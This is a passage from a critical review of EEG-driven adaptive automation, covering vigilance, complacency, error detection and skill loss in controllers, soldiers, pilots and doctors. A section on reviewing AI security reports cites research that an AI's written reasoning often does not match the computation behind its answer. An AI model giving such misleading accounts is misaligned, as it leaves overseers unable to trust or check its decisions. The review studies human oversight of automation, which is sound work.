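Using EEG as the trigger is acceptable in itself, but the researchers needed to judge the result by another measure. It also helps if somebody has checked the EEG score against behaviour. Much the same team attempted this in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (2020). After the reaction-time test described earlier, they reported up to 84% accuracy in classifying the vigilance of professional controllers. This makes the score more credible, but the controllers and scenarios appear to be those from the MINIMA experiment, so the study was not a new test of whether the loop works.

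### What the controllers' eyes showed

Eye tracking could have provided the independent measure, since it was not used to decide when to change the level of automation, and looking at new aircraft sooner is useful for a controller. But the low-automation mode affects this measure directly. It is hard to accept an incoming aircraft by hand without looking at it, and the system highlighted any that the controller ignored. Controllers might therefore have looked sooner because the interface required it, and no sooner than usual once it stopped requiring it.

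The eye-tracking data also raise doubts about the EEG score. When automation stayed high, controllers were not significantly slower to look at new aircraft in periods that the EEG classed as low vigilance than in periods it classed as high. Di Flumeri and colleagues attribute this to nothing having changed within that scenario, but the controllers' vigilance was supposed to be changing, and detecting that mattered most in this condition. With only 14 people, the experiment could have missed a real difference. Still, the score did not clearly predict behaviour in the one scenario where the interface could not have influenced both the score and the behaviour.

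The number of fixations is even weaker evidence for the loop. A fixation is a brief pause of the eyes on one spot, and Di Flumeri and colleagues had planned to treat more fixations per second as a sign of more activity "and therefore vigilance". Controllers made fewer and longer fixations with the adaptive system, so by that standard they were less vigilant. The researchers instead argue that the controllers were processing what they saw more carefully. That could be true, but the researchers would presumably also have counted the opposite result as a success.

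The questionnaires showed no significant differences in mind wandering or workload. The averages mostly went in the direction the researchers had hoped for, with fewer off-task thoughts and less frustration under adaptive automation. The researchers rightly point out that 14 people are too few to detect small differences in ratings. But they also conclude that the controllers performed best and had fewer unrelated thoughts with the adaptive system, and their results do not establish either claim. Four of the ten authors worked for BrainSigns, a company in Rome, and are named on a patent for the classification method. This is another reason to want an independent replication, though it does not make the findings wrong.

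### The missing comparisons

The experiment compared constant high automation with a mixture of high and low, so even if the controllers were more vigilant, it would not show that the EEG made the difference. A timer that switched to low automation every ten minutes might have worked just as well.

Di Flumeri and colleagues recognise this and suggest repeating the adaptive scenario with switches at random times. They predict that random switches would also reduce the decline in vigilance, but by less, because they would not come when the controller needed them. This prediction is plausible, but it is also the main claim to be proved about an EEG-driven system. Freeman's yoked group did about as well as the group with a working loop, which is a reason to doubt it.

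A scenario with low automation throughout would be just as informative. If controllers stayed equally vigilant in it, automating less would be enough, and they would not need to wear electrodes. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the returned tasks from that of the alerts and questions that came with them. *EEG and Eye Tracking Demonstrate Vigilance Enhancement with Challenge Integration* reports that adding challenges to a monotonous task can raise vigilance, so the questions alone might have been enough. If so, a cheap system that asked controllers about the traffic every few minutes would work as well, without changing the automation.

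The most serious gap is that nobody measured how well the controllers did their job. Di Flumeri and colleagues say this was impossible because a controller takes no actions when the automation has total control. They expect this problem, and the use of measures such as EEG, to become more common as automation improves. The lack of behaviour is a real difficulty and makes EEG attractive, but it also counts against their system because it leaves researchers with little to check the EEG against.

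Researchers could get around this by asking the same questions about the traffic at the same times in both scenarios and scoring the answers, or by making the software fail and recording whether the controller notices. Neither result would depend on the EEG score.

No later experiment appears to have made these comparisons with air traffic controllers, but Kosmyna and Maes (2019) used a random control with a simpler system in *AttentivU*. Their 48 participants listened to lectures while wearing a scarf that vibrated when an EEG headband detected a drop in engagement. In another condition, the scarf vibrated at random. The participants were not supervising automation, but the design shows that the control is practical.

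In *Closed-loop cognitive state control*, a theoretical paper with no new data, Mourad (2026) proposes that an intervention timed by a person's state should have to outperform a sham version, generic prompts, the person's own expectations and ordinary rest. Mourad's clearest example of a closed loop with proven benefit is a 2024 trial in which brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease adjusted itself to each patient's signals. For work with machines, Mourad cites the experiments on uninhabited aircraft and on the adaptive display in Toulouse, neither of which measured vigilance during a long watch.

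Ordinary rest may be the hardest of these alternatives for the loop to outperform. Hemmerich and colleagues cite several studies in which breaks at least partly restored vigilance. A break can help an exhausted or a bored controller, so a supervisor can offer one without knowing which of the two theories is right.

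## Do operators notice and correct the automation's errors?

People in a vigilance experiment only watch for signals that a researcher has planted. Most people who oversee automation have to catch the automation's own mistakes while doing other work. They can be wide awake for a whole shift and still miss those mistakes if all their attention goes to the other work.

### Complacency in the laboratory

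*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of this. Forty people worked on a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while the computer monitored a set of gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the computer missed a fault, and the person was supposed to correct it.

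For some participants, the computer caught the same share of faults throughout, while for others its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant automation caught far fewer of its misses than people with the changing automation. But when the gauges were the only task, people caught the misses very efficiently, whether or not the reliability changed. The misses were easy enough to see, so people overlooked them because they had other tasks to do. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

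*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 participants. In each ten-minute period, a pointer drifted from the middle of its gauge 16 times. Usually a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. In the constant condition, the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of the participants and 9 for the other half, leaving two or seven for the participant to catch.

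People whose computer changed in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of its misses, while detection stayed low in the group whose computer had constant reliability. Surprisingly, whether the computer was fairly good or quite bad made no difference within the constant group. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of constancy from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first use it, and stop revising that view if the device always behaves the same way.

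The instructions may have lowered everyone's scores. The researchers told participants to supervise the automation, but also to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated. Someone who neglected the gauges was partly doing as they were told. The instructions can't explain the gap between the groups, because both groups received the same ones.

For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the gauge automation. The constant group then caught more faults than before but never reached the other group's level, even though both groups had been equally good at the task when they first did it by hand.

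Another experiment in the same 1992 report measured how well people monitor a computer while it does the tracking, which the later EEG work on tracking did not. Tasks switched between person and computer every ten minutes on a fixed schedule, and the experimenters programmed the automation to make occasional errors, such as letting the circle drift. Participants later reported noticing 50% of the errors in automated tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. Parasuraman and colleagues call the first two rates adequate, which seems generous given that participants missed at least half of the errors. The rates are rough because only six people monitored each task and they reported the errors from memory.

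### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether adaptive task allocation could remedy poor detection of automation failures. Over three 30-minute sessions, people again steered and managed fuel while the computer monitored the engine gauges. All groups detected failures poorly for the first 40 minutes.

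In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose detection had fallen below a set standard did so. The control groups never took over. When the automation resumed, both groups with a manual period detected significantly more of its failures.

This experiment is good evidence that handing a task back to people for a while can improve how they supervise it afterwards, but it used no brain signals. One group's period of manual control depended on behaviour and the other's only on the clock, and both approaches worked. An airline could adopt the clock-based approach by adding a line to its operating procedures. EEG might pick a better moment than the clock, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would.

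It is also unclear why the manual spell helped. It may have refreshed people's attention to the gauges, reminded them what a fault looks like or upset their fixed view of the automation. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (Farrell and Lewandowsky, 2000) describes a computer model, a network of simple connected units that learns from experience. The model reproduces complacency, the effect of changing reliability and the benefit of returning control to the operator from time to time. If people become complacent in a similar way, by learning that the gauges rarely need them, the engagement index could be a poor guide to who needs a manual spell, because it does not show what a person is engaged with.

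### A brain-driven test

Bailey and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an EEG-driven loop helps people catch automation failures. They recruited 40 students for their first experiment and analyzed the 36 who could do the tasks well enough. Each student did three 15-minute trials, handling tracking, fuel management and gauge monitoring at once. For half of the students, the tracking task switched between manual and automatic according to their own engagement index, and the rest were yoked controls.

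The computer monitored the gauges throughout and failed in either 10% or 35% of cases, depending on the group. As in the earlier experiments, a missing red light signaled a failure, and the student had ten seconds to respond. In 1996, people took back the task they were supposed to supervise, whereas here the EEG moved only the tracking task between person and computer. The loop could therefore improve supervision of the gauges only indirectly, by leaving people with more attention to spare or in a better state to use it.

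Students with a working loop caught 87% of the failures and their yoked partners caught 77%. This difference was not significant, and neither were the differences in tracking, fuel management or workload. But each group had only about 18 people and their scores varied widely, so the loop may still help. By a rough calculation from the published spread, the true difference could be anywhere from 8 points in favour of the yoked schedule to 27 points in favour of the loop. Catching 10 more failures in every hundred would matter a great deal in a cockpit, so somebody should have repeated the study with a much larger group.

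Bailey and colleagues put more emphasis on their results on situation awareness. At the end of each trial the screen went blank, and the students had to recall the readings on five displays around its edge. The loop made no significant difference to recall overall. The researchers also used a 20-item questionnaire about attitudes to everyday automated devices to divide the students into those more and less prone to complacency. The complacency-prone students with yoked schedules recalled the least, while those with a working loop did about as well as the others.

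The evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the loop may protect people who trust automation too much is weaker than it sounds. The effect of the loop depended on complacency (p = 0.015), but the follow-up comparisons they report set the complacency-prone yoked students against the less complacent students in both conditions. They do not report a significant difference between complacency-prone students with and without the loop, which is needed to support the conclusion. Remembering a display is also a limited kind of awareness, since someone could recall the oil pressure perfectly and still have missed every automation failure in the trial.

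### When people did the switching

The second experiment used no EEG. Another 40 students (again 36 in the analysis) could press the space bar to automate the tracking task for ten seconds at a time, and each yoked partner received the same schedule with no control over it.

| Group | Failures caught | Displays recalled | Fuel error | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own EEG switched the task | 87% | 68% | 160 | 59 |
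| Yoked to the EEG group | 77% | 61% | 146 | 63 |
| Switched the task themselves | 89% | 64% | 183 | 73 |
| Yoked to the self-switching group | 82% | 71% | 128 | 60.5 |

The students who did their own switching managed fuel significantly worse than their partners and rated their workload much higher. Bailey and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the extra task of deciding when to ask for help. Students who switched more often also did worse at tracking and reported more workload, but they could easily have been pressing the space bar more because they were already struggling.

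The ten-second limit probably made the button unattractive, because few people who want a break from a task would choose one that lasts only ten seconds. The researchers copied the limit from the average in the EEG experiment. Most of the students left tracking automated only about 7% of the time.

The self-switching group's extra work did not stop them from noticing failures. They caught 89%, slightly more than the EEG group's 87% and not significantly different from their partners' 82%. The only significant difference between the EEG and self-switching groups was in workload. The journal abstract of *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006) also reports better awareness of the displays with the EEG system, but in the longer NASA report that difference was not significant. So the case for letting EEG do the switching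 rests on lower reported effort, and there is no sign that it made people better at catching the machine's errors. A later section discusses whether operators should have the final say over handoffs, which depends on more than effort.

The second experiment also found that students caught 91% of failures when the automation failed often and 80% when it failed less often. The 1992 experiment found no such difference between its two levels of reliability. If the newer finding is right, operators of real systems may catch fewer failures than these students did, because real systems fail less often. Even the "high reliability" automation failed one time in ten, which is too often for an airliner's engine monitor. The students saw several failures in an hour, while a pilot may go years without seeing one.

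### Aid triggered by missed changes

A system can sometimes measure directly whether its operator notices a change. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had 16 young adults run five-minute reconnaissance missions in a US Army simulation. Each supervised one aircraft and one ground vehicle. They identified targets that the aircraft found, sent the ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio calls and pressed the space bar whenever they noticed that an icon on the map had moved. The icon moved eight times in each mission, and people missed most of the moves when they worked without help.

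Software helped by identifying the aircraft's targets. In the fixed condition, it always came on halfway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, it came on then only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four moves. In the manual condition, it never came on.

| Second half of the mission | Manual | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
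| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |

Workload ratings were 42.5, 32.5 and 23.8 out of 100 in the same order. The adaptive aid did significantly better than the fixed aid on map changes and workload, though not on the questions. (The paper gives the gain in map changes as 54% in one place and 34% in another. The percentages above work out at about 35%.)

It is hard to see how adaptation could have caused the 15-percentage-point gap in how many changes people noticed, because the two conditions were almost identical for participants. People missed so many changes that the adaptive aid stayed off in only 4 of the 64 adaptive missions. In the other 60, the same aid started at the same moment as in the fixed condition. The researchers got the same results when they left out the people whose aid had stayed off. Chance could explain the gap, as could a difference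 in procedure that the paper does not mention.

The comparison with manual work is easier to believe. Once the software took over identifying targets, people noticed about twice as many changes elsewhere on the map, so they used at least some of their freed attention to watch it. But those changes were movements, and nobody tested whether participants would have spotted a target the software had misidentified, which is the error an overseer would need to catch.

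### Messages held back from busy soldiers

Honeywell's Communications Scheduler, built for the US Army and DARPA in the early 2000s, used brain signals to control how and when radio messages reached a soldier, in order to protect the soldier's attention. In *Closing the Loop of an Adaptive System with Cognitive State*, Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2004) tested the first version with 12 men who led a platoon through a hostile town in a video game. Five measures, including the engagement index, determined how the system handled each message. It could play the message with a louder warning tone, turn it into text, delay it until after the mission, or repeat it if the signals suggested that the player had not taken it in.

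With the system on, the players knew more about the content of their messages when workload was high. They also took longer to reach their objective, partly because they sometimes stopped walking when they heard a tone.

The repetitions show how well the brain signals identified missed messages. Players acknowledged 72.5% of messages the first time. The system repeated 71.6% of the messages they had not acknowledged, and players responded to 95% of these repeats. It also repeated 23.7% of the messages they had already acknowledged. Per 100 messages, about 20 repeats were useful and 17 were apparently unnecessary. Dorneich and colleagues point out that some of the latter may have been worthwhile, because players may have said "acknowledge" without understanding the message. That possibility is the best argument for using a brain signal here, since a much simpler system could have repeated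 every message that got no reply.

*Neuro-Physiologically-Driven Adaptive Automation to Improve Decision Making Under Stress* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2006) reports an outdoor trial of the second version. Eight male volunteers, none with military experience, walked around a field with a computer in a backpack and electrodes on their heads. Each played a platoon leader who had to keep running counts of soldiers and civilians reported over the radio, send the right squad forward when all three squads were ready, and solve arithmetic problems that interrupted him twice a minute. When the system detected high workload, it sent low-priority messages as text to a handheld screen and kept the important ones on the radio.

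Under a heavy load of messages, accuracy on the counts rose from 67.4% without the system to 95.7% with it, and accuracy in moving the squads rose from 68.2% to 95.8%. But when the researchers asked three questions about the low-priority messages, the share of correct answers fell from 30% without the system to zero with it, because participants using the system had not read the texts.

The 2006 paper's abstract calls this a "slight loss". People had not been taking in much of this information anyway, but they lost all of what they had been taking in. The recorded scores came from only five of the eight volunteers. *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012), a longer account of the same trial, explains that a commander needs to follow messages about other units to avoid firing on friendly troops. The researchers think the loss may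 be acceptable when someone is failing at more urgent tasks. That seems right for most messages, as long as their priority labels are correct. In the trial, the scenario's designer assigned the priorities in advance, and nobody tested what happened when an urgent message was mislabelled. A soldier would have little chance of catching that error, because the system would have put the message on a screen he was too busy to read.

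The designers planned for soldiers to catch up on delayed messages. Once the system started holding messages back, it continued until the soldier's workload had fallen and he had read the backlog and pressed a button to confirm that he had. This prevents him from hearing a new message without the earlier ones that explain it, but does not help with anything that goes wrong before he reads them.

The trial also had no condition in which the system held messages back at random times or throughout. Fewer interruptions would probably improve anyone's counting, so the EEG may have contributed little to the improvement.

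### When the machine takes over at the busiest moment

Any loop that relieves overload gives the machine more to do when the person is busiest and has the least attention to spare for checking it. Honeywell's soldiers illustrate this difficulty.

In an invented example from air traffic control, the controller normally spaces the arriving aircraft, and software takes over when a 20-second average of the controller's EEG indicates overload. Two aircraft are 5 nautical miles apart and must stay at least 3 apart.

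| Time | Event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot of another aircraft reports an engine fire, and the controller starts clearing a route to the runway. | 5.0 miles |
| 20 seconds | The EEG average passes the limit, and the software takes over the spacing. | 5.0 miles |
| 30 seconds | The leading aircraft slows down by 60 knots. The software fails to slow the one behind. | 5.0 miles |
| 90 seconds | The controller is still talking to the crew with the fire. | 4.0 miles |
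| 150 seconds | The two aircraft reach the minimum separation. | 3.0 miles |
| 160 seconds | The emergency is under control, and the controller's workload starts to fall. | 2.8 miles |
| 180 seconds | The EEG average drops below the limit, and the software hands the spacing back. | 2.5 miles |

The EEG reading is accurate throughout, and the loop works as designed. The controller is overloaded, so the software keeps control of the task it is getting wrong. No alarm sounds because the software has not detected its error. When the controller gets the task back, the aircraft are already too close, and the controller needs a few more seconds to see why.

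A defender of the loop can reply that the controller would have been just as busy without it. Someone dealing with an engine fire might also have forgotten to slow the second aircraft, with no software to do it for them. Good automation may therefore be safer, even when poorly supervised, than an exhausted person doing the work badly.

This is a strong reply, and some made-up numbers show when it works. Suppose that overloaded controllers who keep the spacing task make a serious mistake in 5% of emergencies. If the software takes over, the share of emergencies that end with an uncorrected mistake is:

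software's failure rate × (1 − share of failures the controller catches)

If the software fails in 1% of emergencies and the busy controller catches only a fifth of those failures, then 0.8% of emergencies (0.01 × 0.8) end in an uncorrected failure. The takeover is far safer than leaving the controller to cope, even though the oversight is very poor.

But software that fails 1% of the time on an ordinary day may fail much more often in an emergency. Unusual events overload people, and designers are also least likely to have prepared the software for such events. If the software fails in 8% of emergencies and the controller misses 80% of those failures, the rate of uncorrected failures is 0.08 × 0.8, or 6.4%, which is worse than the controller's 5%. The takeover might still be worthwhile if it leaves the controller with more attention for checking. If the controller caught half of the failures,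 the rate would be 0.08 × 0.5, or 4%.

Whether operators notice errors depends largely on where their freed attention goes, and the experiments had different results on this. People in the 1993 experiment checked the gauges well when they had no manual tasks, and those in the Army simulation noticed more on the map when software identified the targets. Soldiers in the field did better at their main tasks but took in nothing from the messages that the system had moved out of their way. Bailey and colleagues could have examined this question, because automation failures occurred during both manual and automatic tracking, but they report only overall detection rates. Separate rates for each mode would have shown whether students used the attention freed by automatic tracking to check the gauges.

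Designers have some choice about which task to automate. A task like steering competes for the operator's attention with checking the automation, so automating it could leave more attention for checking, although the operator then has to supervise the steering too.

### Checking the work of AI

People who review the output of AI systems face a version of the same problem. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a submarine technician who has to manage the boat's combat system and, in the concept it develops, also review an AI's reports on a network of nearly a thousand devices. The AI investigates anything suspicious and writes out its reasoning. A sign of a serious break-in can appear in the same list as a notice about outdated printer software, and some alerts never go away because they come from the way the system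 was installed, so the technician learns to ignore the list.

Security teams on land have similar trouble. According to 2023 figures from the security company Vectra AI, cited by Conklin and colleagues, teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them and regard 83% as false alarms.

One proposal for submarines is that the AI should handle more alerts by itself when the technician is busy and send only the riskiest to a human. The system would estimate workload from what the boat is doing, such as how many other vessels it is tracking and how often it is manoeuvring. It would not use EEG, which its proponents consider too invasive and fragile for a submarine.

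The proposal partly addresses overload by estimating the technician's workload separately from the boat's exposure to cyberattack. During torpedo evasion with no outside connections, workload is high and exposure is low, so the AI can withhold minor alerts. During a routine communications session, the technician has time and the network is more exposed, so more alerts should reach a person. The decision is harder when both are high. The system would then consider how important the alert is and whether the crew can get help from shore, which may be impossible when the boat is deep. An EEG loop for air traffic control could apply the same idea by not taking over a task in situations that the software handles badly.

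Conklin and colleagues recognise that handing more decisions to the AI under load could teach the technician to approve whatever it says. So they want the system to record everything it handles alone and to make a person review a sample of cases from time to time. These forced reviews resemble the ten minutes of manual control in the 1996 experiment, and for the same reason they might work without measuring the operator. But no experiment has tested this design yet, and Conklin and colleagues describe their main claim, that conditions on the boat predict how well people review, as a hypothesis to test.

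Some of the older findings probably carry over to reviewing an AI's reasoning. A reviewer with other duties is likely to check less, and is also likely to form a fixed view of an AI that has been right all week, as operators do with a gauge monitor whose performance never changes. But checking an argument is much harder than checking a gauge. The students in the complacency experiments could see a failure at a glance and correct it with one key. Someone reviewing an AI's reasoning has to read it, understand it and think of what it has left out. Conklin and colleagues also cite research showing that the written reasoning often does not match the computation that produced the answer, so a careful reader may find nothing wrong with the explanation of a wrong decision. A brain signal would be little help with that, since the reader would already be paying attention.

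Singh and colleagues (2025) conducted a long-term study of a working security centre. According to Conklin and colleagues, the study found that analysts used language models to interpret alerts and gather context, but seldom to reach the final decision. Singh and colleagues recommend that such systems present evidence instead of recommendations. Analysts then have to form their own judgement instead of approving the system's, which makes it harder to pass a case without examining it. This also takes longer, which is a problem for analysts who are already overloaded.

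## What happens to the operator's skill?

An operator who notices an automation failure still has to correct it, perhaps by doing a task that the machine has done for months. This can require three skills. Manual skill is the ability to do the task by hand, such as holding an aircraft on course. Diagnostic skill is the ability to work out what has gone wrong. Takeover skill is the ability to do both within seconds of unexpectedly taking control. An operator can keep one of these skills and lose another, so researchers have to test them separately.

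### Airline pilots

Airline pilots have flown with heavy automation for decades, so they are an obvious group to test. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied how much automation the pilots used, and graded their flying in routine and unusual situations. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the previous year.

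The pilots' manual control and instrument scanning were mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental work that automation normally does, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are "no-brainers like tying shoes or riding a bike" and tend to last, while cognitive skills require people to stop and think. If this is right, diagnosis is the greater worry. But nobody had tested these pilots on the same mental tasks earlier in their careers, so the experiment can't show that they had once been better at them.

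*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about manual skill. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand, and their accuracy differed significantly between groups defined by rank and by short-haul or long-haul flying. The paper's title attributes the erosion of skill to automation, but long-haul crews also make only a few flights a month, and this comparison can't separate the two causes. The results don't necessarily conflict with Casner's, since a pilot can fly well enough to earn a good grade and still be less precise than a colleague who practises more.

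Airlines may also be discouraging practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, which covers survey results presented in 2025, attributes the decline partly to restrictive company policies and to pilots' fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their deviations. *ICAO Study*, by Massy-Beresford and Broderick, reports that an International Civil Aviation Organization working group found many pilots too reliant on automation and weak at basic hand-flying. Surveys and working groups are weaker evidence than simulator tests. If the policies are part of the problem, airlines could fix that part without monitoring pilots' brain activity.

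### Doctors working without AI

The most discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centres then used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

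These doctors had been practising for an average of more than 27 years. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, questions whether they could lose skill in three months and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A doctor who has got used to a marker on the screen may search less carefully when there isn't one. That would still harm patients, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

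The AI may not be the cause at all. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed, and their patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

Something else also seems to have changed. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced, although a meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that AI normally raises the rate by about 8 points. Much of the fall in the rate without AI came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The fourteen male doctors' rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that centres with unusually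 high rates at the start might have drifted back towards the average anyway.

A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no deskilling. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

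| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after they stopped using AI were 0.93 times the odds before they started (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below this range, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, although a smaller one is possible. The results for inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret because they gained many months of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

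Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors worked without AI only on some days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so any harm might fade once the AI is gone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study with a weak design, and concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. That caution seems right. Both colonoscopy studies also tested only detection, the first step of diagnosis, while an operator facing an automation failure may also have to work out the cause.

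### Taking over without warning

Takeover skill is hard to study because real emergencies are rare. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* uses the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The automatic flight system detected faulty airspeed readings and soon handed control to the crew. The aircraft then stalled. Investigators listed the absence of any training in flying by hand at high altitude as one of the contributing causes.

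The pilots in this crash were never taught the skill they lacked, so they can't have lost it through automation, though people often cite the crash as an example of that. Automation may have hidden the gap in their training, because it normally did this part of the flying.

*Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques* (Prinzel, Pope and Freeman, 2001) describes a much milder problem, found in an earlier experiment with EEG-driven switching by Prinzel's group. People tracked significantly worse just after a handoff, and their N1 and P3 brain responses became smaller and later, which the researchers took as a sign of higher workload. This happened only when a person's engagement was in the middle of its range at the handoff, so Prinzel and colleagues suggest saving handoffs for very high or very low readings. The participants still knew how to do the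 task but needed a moment to get back into it, and a loop that switches often will put people through that moment often.

### Does returning work protect skill?

Adaptive automation could remedy rusty skills by regularly giving people the work back. Its supporters were already listing skill maintenance as a benefit in the 1980s. Pilots who avoid hand-flying for fear of a reprimand would get some practice anyway, and nobody would have to remember to schedule it. The ten-minute manual period that improved people's monitoring in 1996 gives this idea some support, but the study tested supervision, not skill.

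Parasuraman and colleagues looked for the opposite effect, worse performance after returning to manual control, in the experiment described earlier in which tasks switched every ten minutes. The US Navy helped to fund it. The 24 participants were young adults, mostly students, and none were pilots. Each half-hour session began with ten minutes of steering, gauge monitoring and fuel management by hand. For most participants, the computer then did one of these tasks for ten minutes before they took it back for the last ten. Six people in a comparison group did an unrelated task in the middle period instead. Everyone completed four sessions over two days.

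The researchers found no significant decline in performance on any of their four measures. Average tracking error fell from 135 before the automated period to 128 after it, and reaction time to gauge faults fell from 3.8 to 3.5 seconds. The share of faults that people caught fell from 86% to 83%, but this could easily have been due to chance.

This result is mildly encouraging about short cycles of automation, but it provides almost no evidence about skill over a career. Each person had only 40 minutes of automation in total. They were also still learning the tasks, so improvement with practice could have offset any loss, and they had no long-established skill to lose. Parasuraman and colleagues say the harms of long-term changes in automation remain to be seen, and they expected skill loss to be more likely when people spend long periods without manual control.

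Averaging the scores over ten minutes could also have hidden a brief problem. If someone's tracking error doubled for 30 seconds after a handoff and then returned to normal, their average would rise by only 5%. The EEG-driven experiment that did find worse performance measured it just after the switch.

The Navy-funded experiment set its timing by a clock rather than by brain signals. The experiments at Old Dominion, Toulouse and Forlì did use brain signals, but they measured performance over minutes or hours, and none compared people's unaided skill before and after months of using the system. The claim that neuroadaptive automation preserves skill is therefore still a prediction.

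The Polish result is a reason to doubt this. Doctors there still did nearly half of their colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without AI, but their unaided detection rate fell. If the AI caused that fall, working without it every few days was not enough to prevent the decline.

It also matters which tasks the operator gets back. The NASA loop returned steering, the kind of skill that Casner and colleagues found mostly intact in the pilots they studied. Those pilots had more trouble with navigating and recognising failures, so a loop meant to protect skill should probably return those tasks, although they are harder to hand over for 15 seconds at a time.

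### A practice budget

A loop may return the right task to the operator but at the wrong time for learning. Under negative feedback, the operator gets work when engagement is low and loses it when engagement is high. In most jobs, operators would therefore practice mostly in quiet periods, though they are most likely to need their skill when conditions are difficult.

In this invented example, an operator works 90 quiet hours and 10 demanding ones. Under fixed automation, the operator does 5% of the work by hand in both. Under a schedule, the operator takes over for one hour in every five, whatever is happening. A brain-driven system hands over 30% of the quiet hours to keep the operator alert, but only 5% of the demanding ones, because the operator's workload is usually too high then.

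| Allocation | Quiet hours by hand (of 90) | Demanding hours by hand (of 10) | Total by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4.5 (5%) | 0.5 (5%) | 5 |
| Scheduled | 18 (20%) | 2 (20%) | 20 |
| Brain-driven | 27 (30%) | 0.5 (5%) | 27.5 |

The brain-driven system gives the operator no more practice in demanding conditions than fixed automation does, and a quarter as much as the schedule. A pilot who flies 623 hours a year, the average for pilots in the 747 simulator, would fly by hand in demanding conditions for about 3 hours a year with the brain-driven system and about 12 with the schedule. An airline that counted only total hours of hand flying would still choose the brain-driven system.

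The loop could also take practice away from the people who need it most. An hour of work that an expert finds easy is likely to be demanding for a beginner. If the beginner's EEG shows a high workload, the system takes the task away and the beginner learns nothing from it. The expert keeps the task and continues to improve.

A practice schedule that forced a struggling pilot to keep flying by hand through a storm with passengers on board would be reckless. Operators therefore have to practise for difficult conditions somewhere else, most likely in a simulator. A neuroadaptive system could at least help plan that training by recording which conditions each operator has handled by hand and which the machine has always taken over.

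### Training people with the same signals

The same signals can also help train the operator. In the 2001 memorandum, Prinzel and colleagues tested whether people could learn to regulate their own engagement so that the system would need to intervene less often.

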